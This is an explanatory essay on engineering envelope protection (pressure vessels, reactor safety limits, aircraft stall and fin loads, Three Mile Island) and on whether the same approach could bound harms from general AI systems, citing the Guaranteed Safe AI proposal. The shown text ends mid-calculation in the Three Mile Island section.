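# Why envelope protection depends on a few measurable variables with known failure thresholds, and whether harms from general AI have any

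## The argument and the terms it uses

Envelope protection is automatic action that keeps a machine or an industrial plant within conditions that people accept as safe. Airliners, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and some workshop equipment have it. A device measures a physical quantity and acts when that quantity reaches a value that engineers chose beforehand. Some AI safety researchers would like equally strong protection for general AI systems, the chatbots and software agents that take on almost any task a user can describe. Whether that is possible depends on what makes envelope protection work in engineering, and a portable air compressor is a simple example.

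### A tank, a gauge and a valve

A compressor pumps air into a steel tank, which then feeds tools, tyre inflators or paint sprayers. If the tank wall fails, the energy stored in the compressed air is released all at once. *Market Surveillance* (McDonald and Loo-Morrey, 2025), a study for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined sixteen models on sale in the country. Compressor number 16 has a 100-litre tank with a maximum working pressure of 10 bar (one bar is about the pressure of the atmosphere at sea level). It has two pressure gauges and a relief valve that opens at 8 bar to let air out and closes when the pressure has dropped to 6. To find the pressure at which the tank would fail, the researchers took it off the machine, blocked its vents and drains so that no safety device could relieve the pressure, and pumped in water until it burst at 61 bar.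 They used water because it releases far less energy than air when a tank splits.

This machine illustrates most of the vocabulary of envelope protection. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes, here a closed tank of compressed air with the pump still running. A state variable is a quantity that describes the condition of the system at a given moment, here the pressure. The failure threshold is the value of that variable at which the protected thing fails, as found by theory or test, and for this tank it is 61 bar. The limit is the value that operation may not pass. People normally set it short of the failure threshold, and for this tank they chose 10 bar. The margin is the distance between the limit and the failure threshold, here 51 bar. The operating envelope is the set of values of the chosen state variables within which people accept operation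 as safe, here everything from an empty tank up to 10 bar. The relief valve provides the envelope protection.

An interlock is a device that blocks or stops an action when a measured condition is not met. Compressor 16 also has an interlock, a cut-out that stops it when it gets too hot. The European standard for compressors would allow a maker to leave out the relief valve and rely on pressure sensors instead, provided there are at least two and nobody can adjust them without authority. The sensors may stop the motor, shut off the air supply or open a valve. In such a machine, an interlock could provide all the envelope protection.

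Compressor 14 shows why a limit should not be confused with a failure threshold. Its tank has a limit of 9 bar, but its valve opens at 10. That breaks British law, which allows the pressure to exceed the limit only briefly and by no more than 10 percent, but the tank was not necessarily about to burst. McDonald and Loo-Morrey did not burst that model, but they burst ten others, mainly those whose welds looked worst, at pressures from 61 to 89 bar. None failed at less than six times its limit, although the welding on all sixteen tanks fell short of the required standard. The researchers were cautious about generalizing because they tested only one new tank of each model, and tanks corrode in use.

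### The idea in regulation

Regulators have written this arrangement into law. *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*, which apply in Great Britain, define "safe operating limits" by the point beyond which a system is liable to fail, with a suitable margin of safety. Nobody may operate a pressure system before establishing those limits, and whoever designs or supplies it must provide the protective devices needed to prevent danger. The American rule for air tanks, *§ 1910.169 Air receivers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every tank to have a readily visible gauge and safety valves that can discharge air fast enough to keep the pressure from exceeding the maximum by more than 10 percent. It prohibits any other valve between the tank and its safety valve, since somebody might close it.

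*§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), which dates from December 1968, applies the idea to nuclear reactors in more general terms. It defines safety limits as the limits on "important process variables" that are necessary to protect certain physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. If a variable passes its safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the cause, and wait for the Commission's authorisation before restarting. The operator must also set automatic devices to correct the problem before the variable passes that limit, just as the compressor's valve opens at 8 bar when the limit is 10.

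The rule sets limits on whatever protects the barriers, which makes the engineers' task much simpler. Whether a barrier holds depends on how its materials behave under heat and pressure. As long as it holds, the plant can run without anyone answering the harder question of how a release of radioactivity would injure people, which depends on the wind, where people live and how quickly they leave.

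A guide to plants that reprocess spent reactor fuel, from the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), which regulated American nuclear plants before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, confines safety limits to variables that are "observable and measurable", such as pressures, temperatures, flow rates and concentrations. The guide arranges the values of such a variable in ordered levels, and the values for Compressor 16 match each level.

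| Step in the Atomic Energy Commission's ladder | Purpose | Compressor 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Everyday running | Below 8 bar |
| Operating margin | Room for instrument drift, small errors and ordinary fluctuation | Just below 8 bar |
| Limiting control setting | Protective action starts | 8 bar |
| Safety margin | Room for the action to work, and for inaccurate instruments | 8 to 10 bar |
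| Safety limit | Highest value at which people can be confident that nothing serious will happen | 10 bar |
| Allowance for uncertainty | Room for ignorance about where damage begins | From 10 bar upward |
| Danger zone | Unacceptable consequences may occur, or nobody has analysed them | From some point between 10 and 61 bar |

The Commission's "safety margin" lies on the safe side of the limit. The distance from the limit to the failure threshold, which is the 51 bar counted as the margin on the compressor, includes the Commission's "allowance for uncertainty" and part of its danger zone. The guide also sets a strict test for a safety limit, which is that a variable at that value must pose no hazard to the public even if every other variable is at the top of its operating range. Without such a test, several readings could each be acceptable while the plant was in danger.

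### The argument in four premises

Behind the valve, the statutes and the ladder lies one argument:

1. A few variables track the hazard, so that the system fails only if one of them passes a certain value.
2. Instruments can measure those variables in time to act on the readings.
3. Engineers know the value at which failure occurs.
4. Some action exists that returns the system to safety.

Therefore a limit on those variables, with automatic action to enforce it, prevents the harm.

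The argument is a reconstruction from engineering practice and from the AI papers that apply engineering standards. No regulator sets it out in this form. Its four conditions are, in short, few variables, timely measurement, a known failure threshold and a safe response.

For a single variable the argument comes down to an inequality. Let *S* be the setting at which the device acts, *e* the largest error in its reading, and *r* the fastest rate at which the variable can rise. Let *T* be the time from the reading to the moment when the response takes hold, *L* the limit and *F* the failure threshold. The protection works if

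*S* + *e* + *rT* ≤ *L* < *F*

and if the variable stops rising once the response has taken hold. On compressor 16, *S* is 8 bar and *L* is 10. The standard for relief valves tolerates an error of 4 percent, which is 0.32 bar at that setting, so the pressure may rise by another 1.68 bar while the valve opens and still not pass the limit. The Atomic Energy Commission's guide asks designers to allow for the same things when they choose a setting: response times, the way the process behaves in a sudden change, and errors of calibration.

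The argument needs each of its premises, as the same kind of tank shows when one fails. In a plain cylinder, pressure is a good measure of the hazard because it largely determines the stress in the wall. In a fire, it is no longer reliable. A literature review, the Health and Safety Executive's *Response of large pressure vessels in the process industries to excess pressure* (2020), notes that an overheated wall can weaken so much that a vessel bursts within its design pressure. The gauge would show an acceptable reading until the vessel burst. The remedy is to monitor the wall's temperature as well, and the argument still holds as long as only a few such variables have to be added.

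On a compressor, the pressure itself pushes the valve open, so timely measurement requires no separate instrument or computer. The valve must still work, though, and on compressor 15 it opened unreliably. With only a gauge, protection would have depended on whoever happened to be looking at it.

The premise that the failure threshold is known is somewhat stronger than the argument needs. The Atomic Energy Commission conceded that engineers can seldom locate the exact point at which consequences become unacceptable, partly because it shifts with the values of other variables. They need only a value they can defend as being on the safe side of that point. For an intact pressure vessel, they can calculate one from the strength of the steel. The Health and Safety Executive's review puts the bursting pressure at no less than 2.35 times the maximum allowable working pressure. Undetected corrosion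 or cracks could lower the bursting pressure significantly, so the British regulations require a competent person to examine pressure vessels periodically, in effect to check that the threshold has not fallen.

When a pressure system holds air, a safe response is simple, because a valve can release the air into the room. British law requires any device that discharges the contents of a pressure system to do so safely, so far as is practicable, which is much harder with a poisonous gas. Shutting down can also be unsafe. If a reprocessing plant exceeds a safety limit, 10 CFR 50.36 calls for corrective action or a shutdown "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety".

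Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only the hazard that the variables track. Except for steam, the "danger" covered by the British regulations is danger from a fluid's pressure, not from its other harmful properties. A tank of toxic gas can comply with every pressure limit and still poison someone through a leaking joint. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis for each hazard they can identify, so the method also depends on their ability to list the hazards.

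### Why AI researchers borrow it

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect AI systems to become at least as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and conclude that AI developers should have to meet requirements at least as strict. In their view, tests alone cannot show that a system meets them. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. To support their case for theory over trial and error, they compare AI safety with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison assumes that AI failures can be analysed in a similar way to those of bridges, which fail under loads that engineers can calculate,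 in materials that they can test.

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In the compressor example, the world model would be the physics of air and steel, the specification would be the 10 bar limit, and the verifier would show that the valve opens early and wide enough.

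A relief valve responds to what is happening in the tank, whereas much of this checking would take place before the system acts, and it can be no better than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> that the system will stay within its specification. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps. They therefore also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, which switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would not do.

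This part of the proposal describes envelope protection without using the term. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write specifications that keep a robot or a drone inside a safe region, but that it is much harder to specify what counts as "harmful" advice from a chatbot. A drone's position and speed can be measured, and its designers know what happens when it hits a wall. It is an open question whether a few variables track the harms that general AI systems can cause, whether anyone can measure those variables in time, whether they have a known failure threshold, and whether a safe response exists.

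## How a hazard reduces to a few variables

At its 10 bar limit, the tank of compressor 16 holds roughly 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules of air. A complete description of that air would list the position and velocity of every molecule, but the relief valve responds only to pressure. Pressure is enough because the steel responds to the total force of the impacts, and the molecules move almost independently. The relative random variation in a sum of *N* roughly independent contributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, and in this tank it is about one part in five trillion. Countless arrangements of molecules therefore press on the wall equally hard, so a tank that can withstand one of them can withstand the others.

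### When a few numbers are enough

A set of variables is sufficient for a hazard if, once their values are fixed, nothing else about the system affects whether it fails. To put this exactly, let *x* be the complete state of the system at some moment and *X* the set of states under consideration. Let *H*(*x*) be 1 if the protected thing fails in state *x* and 0 if it does not, and let *v*(*x*) be the list of values that the chosen variables take in that state. The variables are sufficient over *X* if, for every two states *x* and *y* in *X*,

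*v*(*x*) = *v*(*y*) implies *H*(*x*) = *H*(*y*).

One counterexample refutes the claim that a list of variables is sufficient to determine whether a system fails. If two states have identical values for every variable on the list but the system fails in only one of them, the list is incomplete.

Envelope protection needs slightly less. It requires only a region *E* of values such that *H*(*x*) = 0 whenever *v*(*x*) lies in *E*, and an operating envelope is meant to be such a region. States with values outside *E* may be safe or unsafe. If engineers draw *E* cautiously, they lose some performance because they rule out some safe states, but they no longer have to know everything that happens beyond the boundary.

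Whether a few variables are enough to predict a hazard always depends on *X*, the set of cases considered. Pressure alone is enough to predict whether a sound tank will burst at ordinary temperatures, but not once *X* includes tanks in a fire. Much of safety engineering consists of keeping *X* small. Periodic inspection, for example, does this by removing corroded tanks from service.

### The stalling wing

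The airflow over an aircraft's wing is too complicated to describe in full, but whether the wing stalls depends mostly on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, around 15 degrees for a typical plain wing. Beyond that, the flow separates from the upper surface and lift falls, which pilots call a stall.

Most pilots learn to avoid stalls by watching their airspeed. The reason is in the formula for lift,

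*L* = ½*ρV*²*SC*<sub>L</sub>,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C*<sub>L</sub> the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack and reaches its maximum, *C*<sub>Lmax</sub>, at the critical angle. The load factor *n* is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight *W*, and in steady level flight it is 1. Setting the lift equal to *nW* and the coefficient to its maximum gives the lowest speed at which the wing can do its job:

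*V*<sub>stall</sub> = √(2*nW* / (*ρSC*<sub>Lmax</sub>))

In a banked turn, only the vertical part of the lift holds the aircraft up. To keep its height at a bank angle *φ*, the aircraft needs a load factor of 1/cos *φ*. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so *n* is 2 and the stall speed rises by a factor of √2. For an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight (a knot is 1.85 kilometres per hour), the formula gives these speeds:

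| Situation | Change in the formula | Stall speed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady level flight | None | 100 knots |
| 20 percent more weight | *W* × 1.2 | 110 knots |
| Air half as dense | *ρ* × 0.5 | 141 knots |
| Level turn at 60 degrees of bank | *n* = 2 | 141 knots |
| The same turn with 20 percent more weight | *n* = 2, *W* × 1.2 | 155 knots |
| Nose lowered so that the wing carries half the weight | *n* = 0.5 | 71 knots |

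At 120 knots this aircraft flies comfortably in level flight but cannot hold the 60-degree turn without stalling. Speed alone is therefore not sufficient. Speed, weight, density and load factor together are, but the lift formula shows that they matter only through the combination 2*nW*/(*ρV*²*S*), which is the lift coefficient that the wing has to produce. The angle of attack largely determines that coefficient, and in every row of the table the wing stalls at the same angle. A small vane on the side of the fuselage, turning with the airflow, can therefore replace a calculation with four inputs, one of which changes constantly as the engines burn fuel. (An ordinary airspeed indicator already deals with one of them. It responds to ½*ρV*², so it shows nearly the same speed at the stall in thin air as in dense air.)

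The critical angle changes when the flaps or slats extend, because they change the shape of the wing. It also changes near the speed of sound and when there is ice on the wing. To account for the flaps, designers give the flight computers a different limit for each flap setting.

Airbus has built such limits into its airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988. Computers convert the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal flight, pulling the stick back commands a higher load factor. Above a certain angle of attack, the stick's position sets the angle directly, and holding it fully back gives a maximum angle slightly below the stall. If the angle keeps increasing, the engines automatically go to full thrust.

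The computers also limit load factor and speed, because the wing can fail in ways unrelated to stalling. They keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5 with the flaps retracted, and between 0 and 2 with them extended, which protects the structure from bending too far. If the aircraft goes somewhat beyond its maximum operating speed, they raise the nose to slow it down. The 67-degree bank limit fits the load factor limit, since a level turn at that angle needs a load factor of about 2.6.

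Stalling can help protect the structure by limiting the load when the pilot pitches the aircraft up. At a load factor of 2.5, the aircraft in the table would stall at 158 knots. If it is flying slower than that and the pilot pulls back hard, the wing stalls before its lift reaches 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. Engineers use this relation to choose the design manoeuvring speed, an airspeed below which the aircraft should survive a full, abrupt movement of a control.

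### The reactor core

In a stall, a cheap instrument can measure the best variable directly. Nuclear reactor fuel is a harder case, because nobody can measure the quantity that matters most. A large pressurised-water reactor has about 50,000 fuel rods, thin metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. Water at about 155 bar flows between them and carries the heat away. Small bubbles forming on a rod's surface improve the cooling, because they take up heat and stir the water as they break away. But if the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, a transition engineers call departure from nucleate boiling. The film insulates the metal, and the rod's temperature rises sharply.

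At each point on each rod there is a critical heat flux, the rate of heat flow per unit of area at which the film would form. Dividing it by the actual heat flux gives a ratio that must stay above 1 everywhere by some margin. Measuring this ratio directly would require instruments along every rod, so engineers instead calculate its lowest value anywhere in the core for many combinations of total power, water pressure and water temperature, using pessimistic assumptions about how unevenly the rods share the power. The combinations at which that value equals the smallest acceptable ratio form a boundary, usually drawn as a set of curves of temperature against power, with one curve for each pressure. The water must be cooler at higher power and can be hotter at higher pressure, because pressure raises its boiling point. The three variables are sufficient in the one-sided sense. They don't determine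 the lowest ratio exactly, but if the assumptions hold, keeping them inside the boundary keeps that ratio high enough.

Even power can be inferred from something simpler. The heat that water picks up equals its mass flow multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature, so at a steady flow the rise tracks the power. A March 1977 report on Westinghouse reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, makes available, explains the automatic shutdowns that rely on this. They compare the temperature of the water leaving the reactor vessel with that of the water entering it, and use the difference, Δ*T*, as their main measurement. Leaving out the terms that correct for delays, the reactor shuts down when Δ*T* exceeds

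Δ*T*<sub>0</sub> [*K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>2</sub>(*T* − *T*<sub>0</sub>) + *K*<sub>3</sub>(*P* − *P*<sub>0</sub>) − *f*(*I*)].

Here Δ*T*<sub>0</sub> is the difference at full power, *T* the average water temperature, *P* the pressure, and *T*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>0</sub> their normal values. *I* is the difference in power between the upper and lower halves of the core. Engineers choose the constants and the function *f* for each plant. The setting drops when the water is hotter, the pressure is lower or the power is badly distributed, so that it follows the boundary.

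Together these measurements serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that cannot be measured directly. Such a proxy is reliable only while the physical relationship between the two quantities holds. If the water leaving the core began to boil in bulk, for example, extra heat would make steam instead of raising the temperature, and Δ*T* would no longer track the power. The core limit therefore also rules out conditions that would make this water boil.

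The calculation also relies on other assumptions, such as a minimum flow of water. The Code of Federal Regulations makes such assumptions binding. If the analysis of an accident that threatens a barrier starts from a particular process variable, design feature or operating restriction, the plant's licence must include a condition that preserves it. An operator that cannot meet the condition must shut the plant down or follow a prescribed remedy. The operator therefore has a legal duty to keep the reactor inside *X*, as defined above.

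Boiling-water reactors, whose water is meant to boil, need a different list. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, their safety limits cover coolant pressure, the water level in the vessel and, at high pressure and flow, the minimum critical power ratio. This ratio is calculated by dividing the power at which a bundle of fuel rods might lose its cooling by the bundle's actual power. At low pressure or low flow, a limit on the reactor's total power replaces the limit on this ratio. The same hazard can therefore require different variables in different conditions.

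The manual also explains that the core has fewer strings of detectors than bundles of fuel, so operators use readings from one place to estimate conditions at another that has no detectors. A few readings can describe a large core this way if the operators keep those places alike. This is why the manual calls the symmetry of the control rods, which absorb neutrons to regulate power, "of the utmost importance".

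### American Airlines flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 flying as American Airlines flight 587 left New York's John F. Kennedy airport and flew into the wake of another airliner. The first officer responded with the control wheel and the pedals that move the rudder, the hinged surface at the back of the tail fin. He pushed the rudder as far as it would go to the right, then left, right, left and right again. About seven seconds after he began, the fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

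The aircraft was flying at about 250 knots. American's operating manual gave its manoeuvring speed as 270.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, established what had happened to the fin. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) compares the load in flight with two values used in certification. Limit load is the highest load that engineers expect in service, and an aircraft should meet it about once in its life. Ultimate load is 1.5 times as high, and the structure must bear it for three seconds without failing. In 1986 Airbus had also loaded a structurally identical fin until it broke. The bending moment where the fin joins the fuselage, a measure of how hard the air is trying to snap it off sideways, was as follows:

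| Load on the fin | Bending moment (million newton-metres) | Multiple of limit load |
|---|---|---|
| Limit load | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Ultimate load | 1.29 | 1.5 |
| Fracture in Airbus's 1986 test | 1.68 | 1.95 |
| Flight 587 when the fin separated | 1.58 to 1.84 | 1.83 to 2.14 |

The fin broke at about the load that had broken the test fin, so the failure threshold Airbus already had was correct. Investigators found no fatigue or earlier deterioration in the fractures, and no mechanical fault that could have moved the rudder by itself.

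The hazard also reduced to a few variables. The NTSB explains that, at a given altitude and airspeed, the load on the fin depends chiefly on the rudder angle and the sideslip angle, which is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side. Airbus had a linear model, based on wind-tunnel measurements, that related the load to both angles. Because the model could overestimate the load at very large angles, where the air starts to separate from the fin, the investigators had Airbus simulate the airflow in more detail. The investigators gave their final figures as a range, partly because they were uncertain of the exact angles.

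The certification rule required designers to consider only one way that sideslip could build up, in which the pilot pushes the rudder fully to one side and holds it there. The aircraft swings round, overshoots to between 1.5 and 1.6 times its eventual sideslip, and settles. The pilot then returns the rudder to neutral. During the overshoot, the forces from the rudder and the sideslip partly cancel. If the pilot instead reverses the rudder at that point, the two forces act in the same direction, and the next swing can be larger. On flight 587, the first rudder movement did not produce enough load to break the fin, but the next four built up enough sideslip to do so. If the first officer had stopped at any moment before the fin separated, the aircraft's natural stability would have brought the sideslip back almost to zero.

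Flight 587 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that airspeed and rudder angle are sufficient to determine whether the fin is safe. The A300-600 had a device that reduced the available rudder travel as airspeed increased, so in effect it protected the fin through those two variables. They were enough for a single push on the pedal. But if one aircraft is flying straight and another is already swinging hard in the wrong direction, the first aircraft's fin can survive at an airspeed and rudder angle at which the second's may not.

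Many pilots had relied on airspeed alone. A manager at American told the NTSB that most of the airline's pilots believed they could push the rudder right, left and right again without damage as long as they stayed below manoeuvring speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, encouraged this belief by advising in a handbook that below this speed "any combination of flight control usage" should not create an excessive load. Engineers, however, had designed only for one full control movement at a time, in pitch, roll or yaw, followed by a return to steady flight. Stalling protects a wing from overload when the pilot pulls back at low speed, but it does not relieve the fin in time, and parts of the fin were already beginning to stall when it broke.

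Some engineers understood the physics. At the NTSB's hearing, an FAA engineer explained that repeated rudder movements at the right frequency could increase the sideslip until it overloaded the aircraft. He also testified that nothing since 1953 had given the agency reason to think the design loads for the fin were inadequate. The people who wrote the rule had seen no reason to expect a pilot to make such movements, yet there had been warnings. On an Interflug flight in 1991 and on American Airlines flight 903 in 1997, pilots moved the rudder back and forth while trying to regain control, and the loads reached 1.55 and 1.53 times limit load, both above ultimate load. Those fins held because they were stronger than the rules required. The load figures in Airbus's list of such events date from early 2002, after the crash, and an inspection that March found damage at the fin attachment of the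 flight 903 aircraft. A list of variables can look complete for decades if the situations that would expose a gap are rare, or if the structure has enough spare strength to survive them.

Regulators first corrected the flight manuals. The FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) requires manuals to warn that rapid, large, alternating control movements, or full movements in more than one axis at once, may break the structure at any speed. The aircraft itself was unchanged, so the measure depended on pilots remembering the warning in a sudden upset. An earlier incident had already given reason to doubt that they would. In 2008, after years of revised training and manuals, the crew of Air Canada flight 190 reversed the rudder four times and exceeded limit load by 29 percent.

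The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) introduced the design rule 21 years after the accident. It requires new airliner designs with powered rudders to withstand a full push on one pedal, then three full reversals and a return to neutral, with each reversal made at the moment of greatest sideslip. Because this sequence is so rare, the resulting load counts as an ultimate load and is not multiplied by the 1.5 safety factor. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adopted a similar rule in 2018 that also covers unpowered rudders.

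Airbus and the aircraft maker Textron asked for one reversal instead of three. They argued that one would cover every known event except flight 587, that the stricter test could make aircraft heavier, and that better training would do more good. The FAA disagreed, partly because a survey begun in 2006 had shown that many pilots, even after specific training, did not know they should avoid reversals. It also rejected Airbus's suggestion of a cockpit warning, since pilots tend to make these movements when startled and busy.

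The choice of three reversals rests on data from the manufacturers, which showed that the maximum sideslip hardly increases after the third full reversal. No rule could list every sequence of pedal movements a pilot might make, but one standard sequence can therefore represent much longer ones. This let regulators bound the effect of the pedals on the fin without predicting what a frightened pilot would do. The FAA expects most manufacturers to comply through the software that controls the rudder, which would make the remedy another form of envelope protection.

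## Whether the variables can be read in time to reach a safe state

Once engineers know which variables track a hazard, they need to read them early enough to act, and they need an action that leaves the machine in a state where it can safely stay. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, automatic systems shut down a nuclear reactor within seconds of a fault and started its emergency pumps two minutes later. The core still partly melted because the operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and turned the pumps down.

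### Direct readings, inferences and blind spots

The gauge on an air tank and the vane on an aircraft's fuselage each measure a variable directly. Other variables, such as the water level in a boiling-water reactor, have to be inferred through a model. The NRC explains that sensors in these reactors compare the pressure low in the vessel with the pressure under a reference column, a pipe full of water that connects to the steam at the top of the vessel. The pressure difference corresponds to the difference in height between the water in the vessel and the water in the column. If the column breaks, its water flashes to steam and the column weighs less, so the vessel appears fuller than it is. Extra sensors on the same column don't help, because they share the fault.

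A variable can also have no effect on the available readings. The pressure gauge on an air tank shows the same pressure whether the wall is sound or badly corroded, so watching it for longer doesn't reveal the corrosion.

Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines, has an exact test for whether a set of instruments can determine a system's internal state. The test is based on observability, a concept the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over a period of time, together with any known inputs, determine that state. Suppose that *n* state variables, written together as *x*, change according to d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, and that the instruments read *y* = *Cx*, where *A* and *C* are constant matrices. Differentiating *y* repeatedly gives d*y*/d*t* = *CAx*, then d²*y*/d*t*² = *CA*²*x*, and so on. The readings determine the state exactly when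 *n* of these equations, including *y* = *Cx*, are independent, which means that the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*<sup>*n*−1</sup> has rank *n*. The stack stops at *CA*<sup>*n*−1</sup> because higher powers of *A* add no independent equations.

If a tank holds *m* tonnes of water and loses *q* tonnes a minute through a steady leak, then d*m*/d*t* = −*q* and d*q*/d*t* = 0. The two unknowns are *m* and *q*, so the rank must be 2.

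| Sensor | *C* | *CA* | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge, which reads *m* | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 | Yes |
| Flow meter in the leak, which reads *q* | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | No |

Someone who reads 50 tonnes on the level gauge, and 49 a minute later, knows how much water is left and how fast it is leaking. With only the flow meter, they would know that the tank is losing 1 tonne a minute but not how much water is left, so they couldn't tell whether it would run dry in 50 minutes or in 5.

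The test assumes exact readings and a correct model. If the level gauge can be off by half a tonne either way, a leak rate calculated from two readings a minute apart could be wrong by one tonne a minute, which is as large as the leak itself. With readings ten minutes apart, the possible error falls to a tenth of that. Inferring a variable can therefore use up time that the protection needs.

### Time available and time needed

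The inequality given earlier for a single variable used one figure, *T*, for the delay before the response takes hold. With that delay split into its steps, protection works only if

*D*/*r* > *t*<sub>sense</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub>

where *D* is the distance from the alarm setting to the failure threshold, *r* is again the rate at which the variable rises, and the three times are those needed to sense the problem, decide what to do and make the response take hold. To stay within a limit as well, engineers measure *D* to the limit instead.

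Imagine a chemical vessel that is heating at 2 degrees a minute and, when it reaches the alarm temperature, has 30 degrees left before it fails. That leaves 15 minutes. The sensor takes 1 minute to respond, an operator takes 10 to work out what is wrong, and the cooling takes 6 to stop the rise. The total is 17 minutes, so the vessel fails. A controller that starts the cooling automatically needs only 7 minutes, and the temperature peaks 16 degrees short of the threshold. The result also depends on how the vessel heats up:

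| Decision made by | Heating rate | Minutes available | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steady 2 degrees a minute | 15 | 17 |
| Controller | Steady 2 degrees a minute | 15 | 7 |
| Controller | Steady 4 degrees a minute | 7.5 | 7 |
| Controller | 2 degrees a minute at first, doubling with every 10 degrees | 6.3 | 7 |

The last row uses a common rule of thumb for how chemical reactions speed up as they get hotter. When the alarm sounds, this vessel is heating no faster than the one in the second row, but even automatic cooling comes too late.

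Sensors can also be slow to respond. For a small leak in a boiling-water reactor, NRC staff accepted a calculation that core temperature sensors would not respond until at least 10 minutes after the water had dropped below the top of the fuel. During that time, the temperature sensors would indicate that the core was covered, while the water-level instruments would indicate that it was not.

Operators may also need a long time to decide. An NRC guide to accident instruments says that reactor shutdown and emergency cooling are automatic because operators may find it difficult to determine immediately what has happened. The American design criteria for reactors, *10 CFR 50 App A* in the Code of Federal Regulations, require a protection system that senses accident conditions and starts the necessary equipment automatically. Even a fast response cannot prevent a harm that shows only after the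 act that caused it.

### Reaching a state that is safe to stay in

A reactor can be shut down by dropping its control rods into the core. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods up, so they fall if the power fails. This fits *10 CFR 50 App A*, which requires that a protection system fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected.

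The rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material left in the fuel keeps giving off heat as it decays, so the reactor is safe only as long as something keeps cooling it. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 percent of full power, or around 160 megawatts in a reactor the size of the one at Three Mile Island. An hour later it is still roughly 1 percent. The design criteria therefore call for one system to remove decay heat and another to cool the core after a leak. Each must work despite a single failure, whether its electricity comes from the plant or from the grid.

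An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its protection has to return it to controlled flight. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack. The aircraft loses height while it regains speed, so a recovery that works at 10,000 metres may be impossible just above the ground.

An airliner in flight also has no safe state to fall back on when its sensors fail, whereas a reactor can be designed to shut down when it loses a measurement. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft, and the flight computers, lacking reliable speeds, switched to a mode without stall protection. The pilots pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

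### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a pressurised-water reactor, was running at 97 percent of full power. Its pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, held water with a cushion of steam above it to control the pressure. A relief valve at the top would open if the pressure rose too high, and operators could close a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve stuck open.

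| Time | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 a.m. | Pumps feeding the steam generators stop, pressure rises and the relief valve opens | Alarms begin, more than 100 within minutes |
| 8 seconds later | Control rods drop | |
| 13 seconds | Relief valve should close but sticks open | A light suggests that it has closed |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start, adding about 3,800 litres a minute | Pressurizer level is rising, pressure is falling |
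| About 4½ minutes | Operators cut the flow to less than 380 litres a minute | Pressurizer level still looks too high |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the cooling circuit starts to boil | Pressurizer level rises further |
| 4:11 a.m. | Escaped water collects in the containment building | High-water alarm |
| 5:14 to 5:41 a.m. | Operators stop the main coolant pumps | Pumps have been vibrating severely |
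| 6:15 a.m. | Water is below the top of the core | Radiation alarms |
| 6:22 a.m. | Operators close the block valve | Pressure begins to rise |
| About 7:20 a.m. | Operators turn the emergency pumps up again, for 18 minutes | More radiation alarms |

The vessel that held the core had no water-level gauge. A gauge had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators used the pressurizer level as a proxy.

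A simplified calculation shows why the proxy failed. Let *V* be the volume of the cooling circuit outside the pressurizer, *w* the total volume of water, and *b* the volume of steam bubbles outside the pressurizer. The circuit outside the pressurizer then holds *V* − *b* of water, and the pressurizer holds the rest:

*w* − (*V* − *b*) = *w* + *b* − *V*

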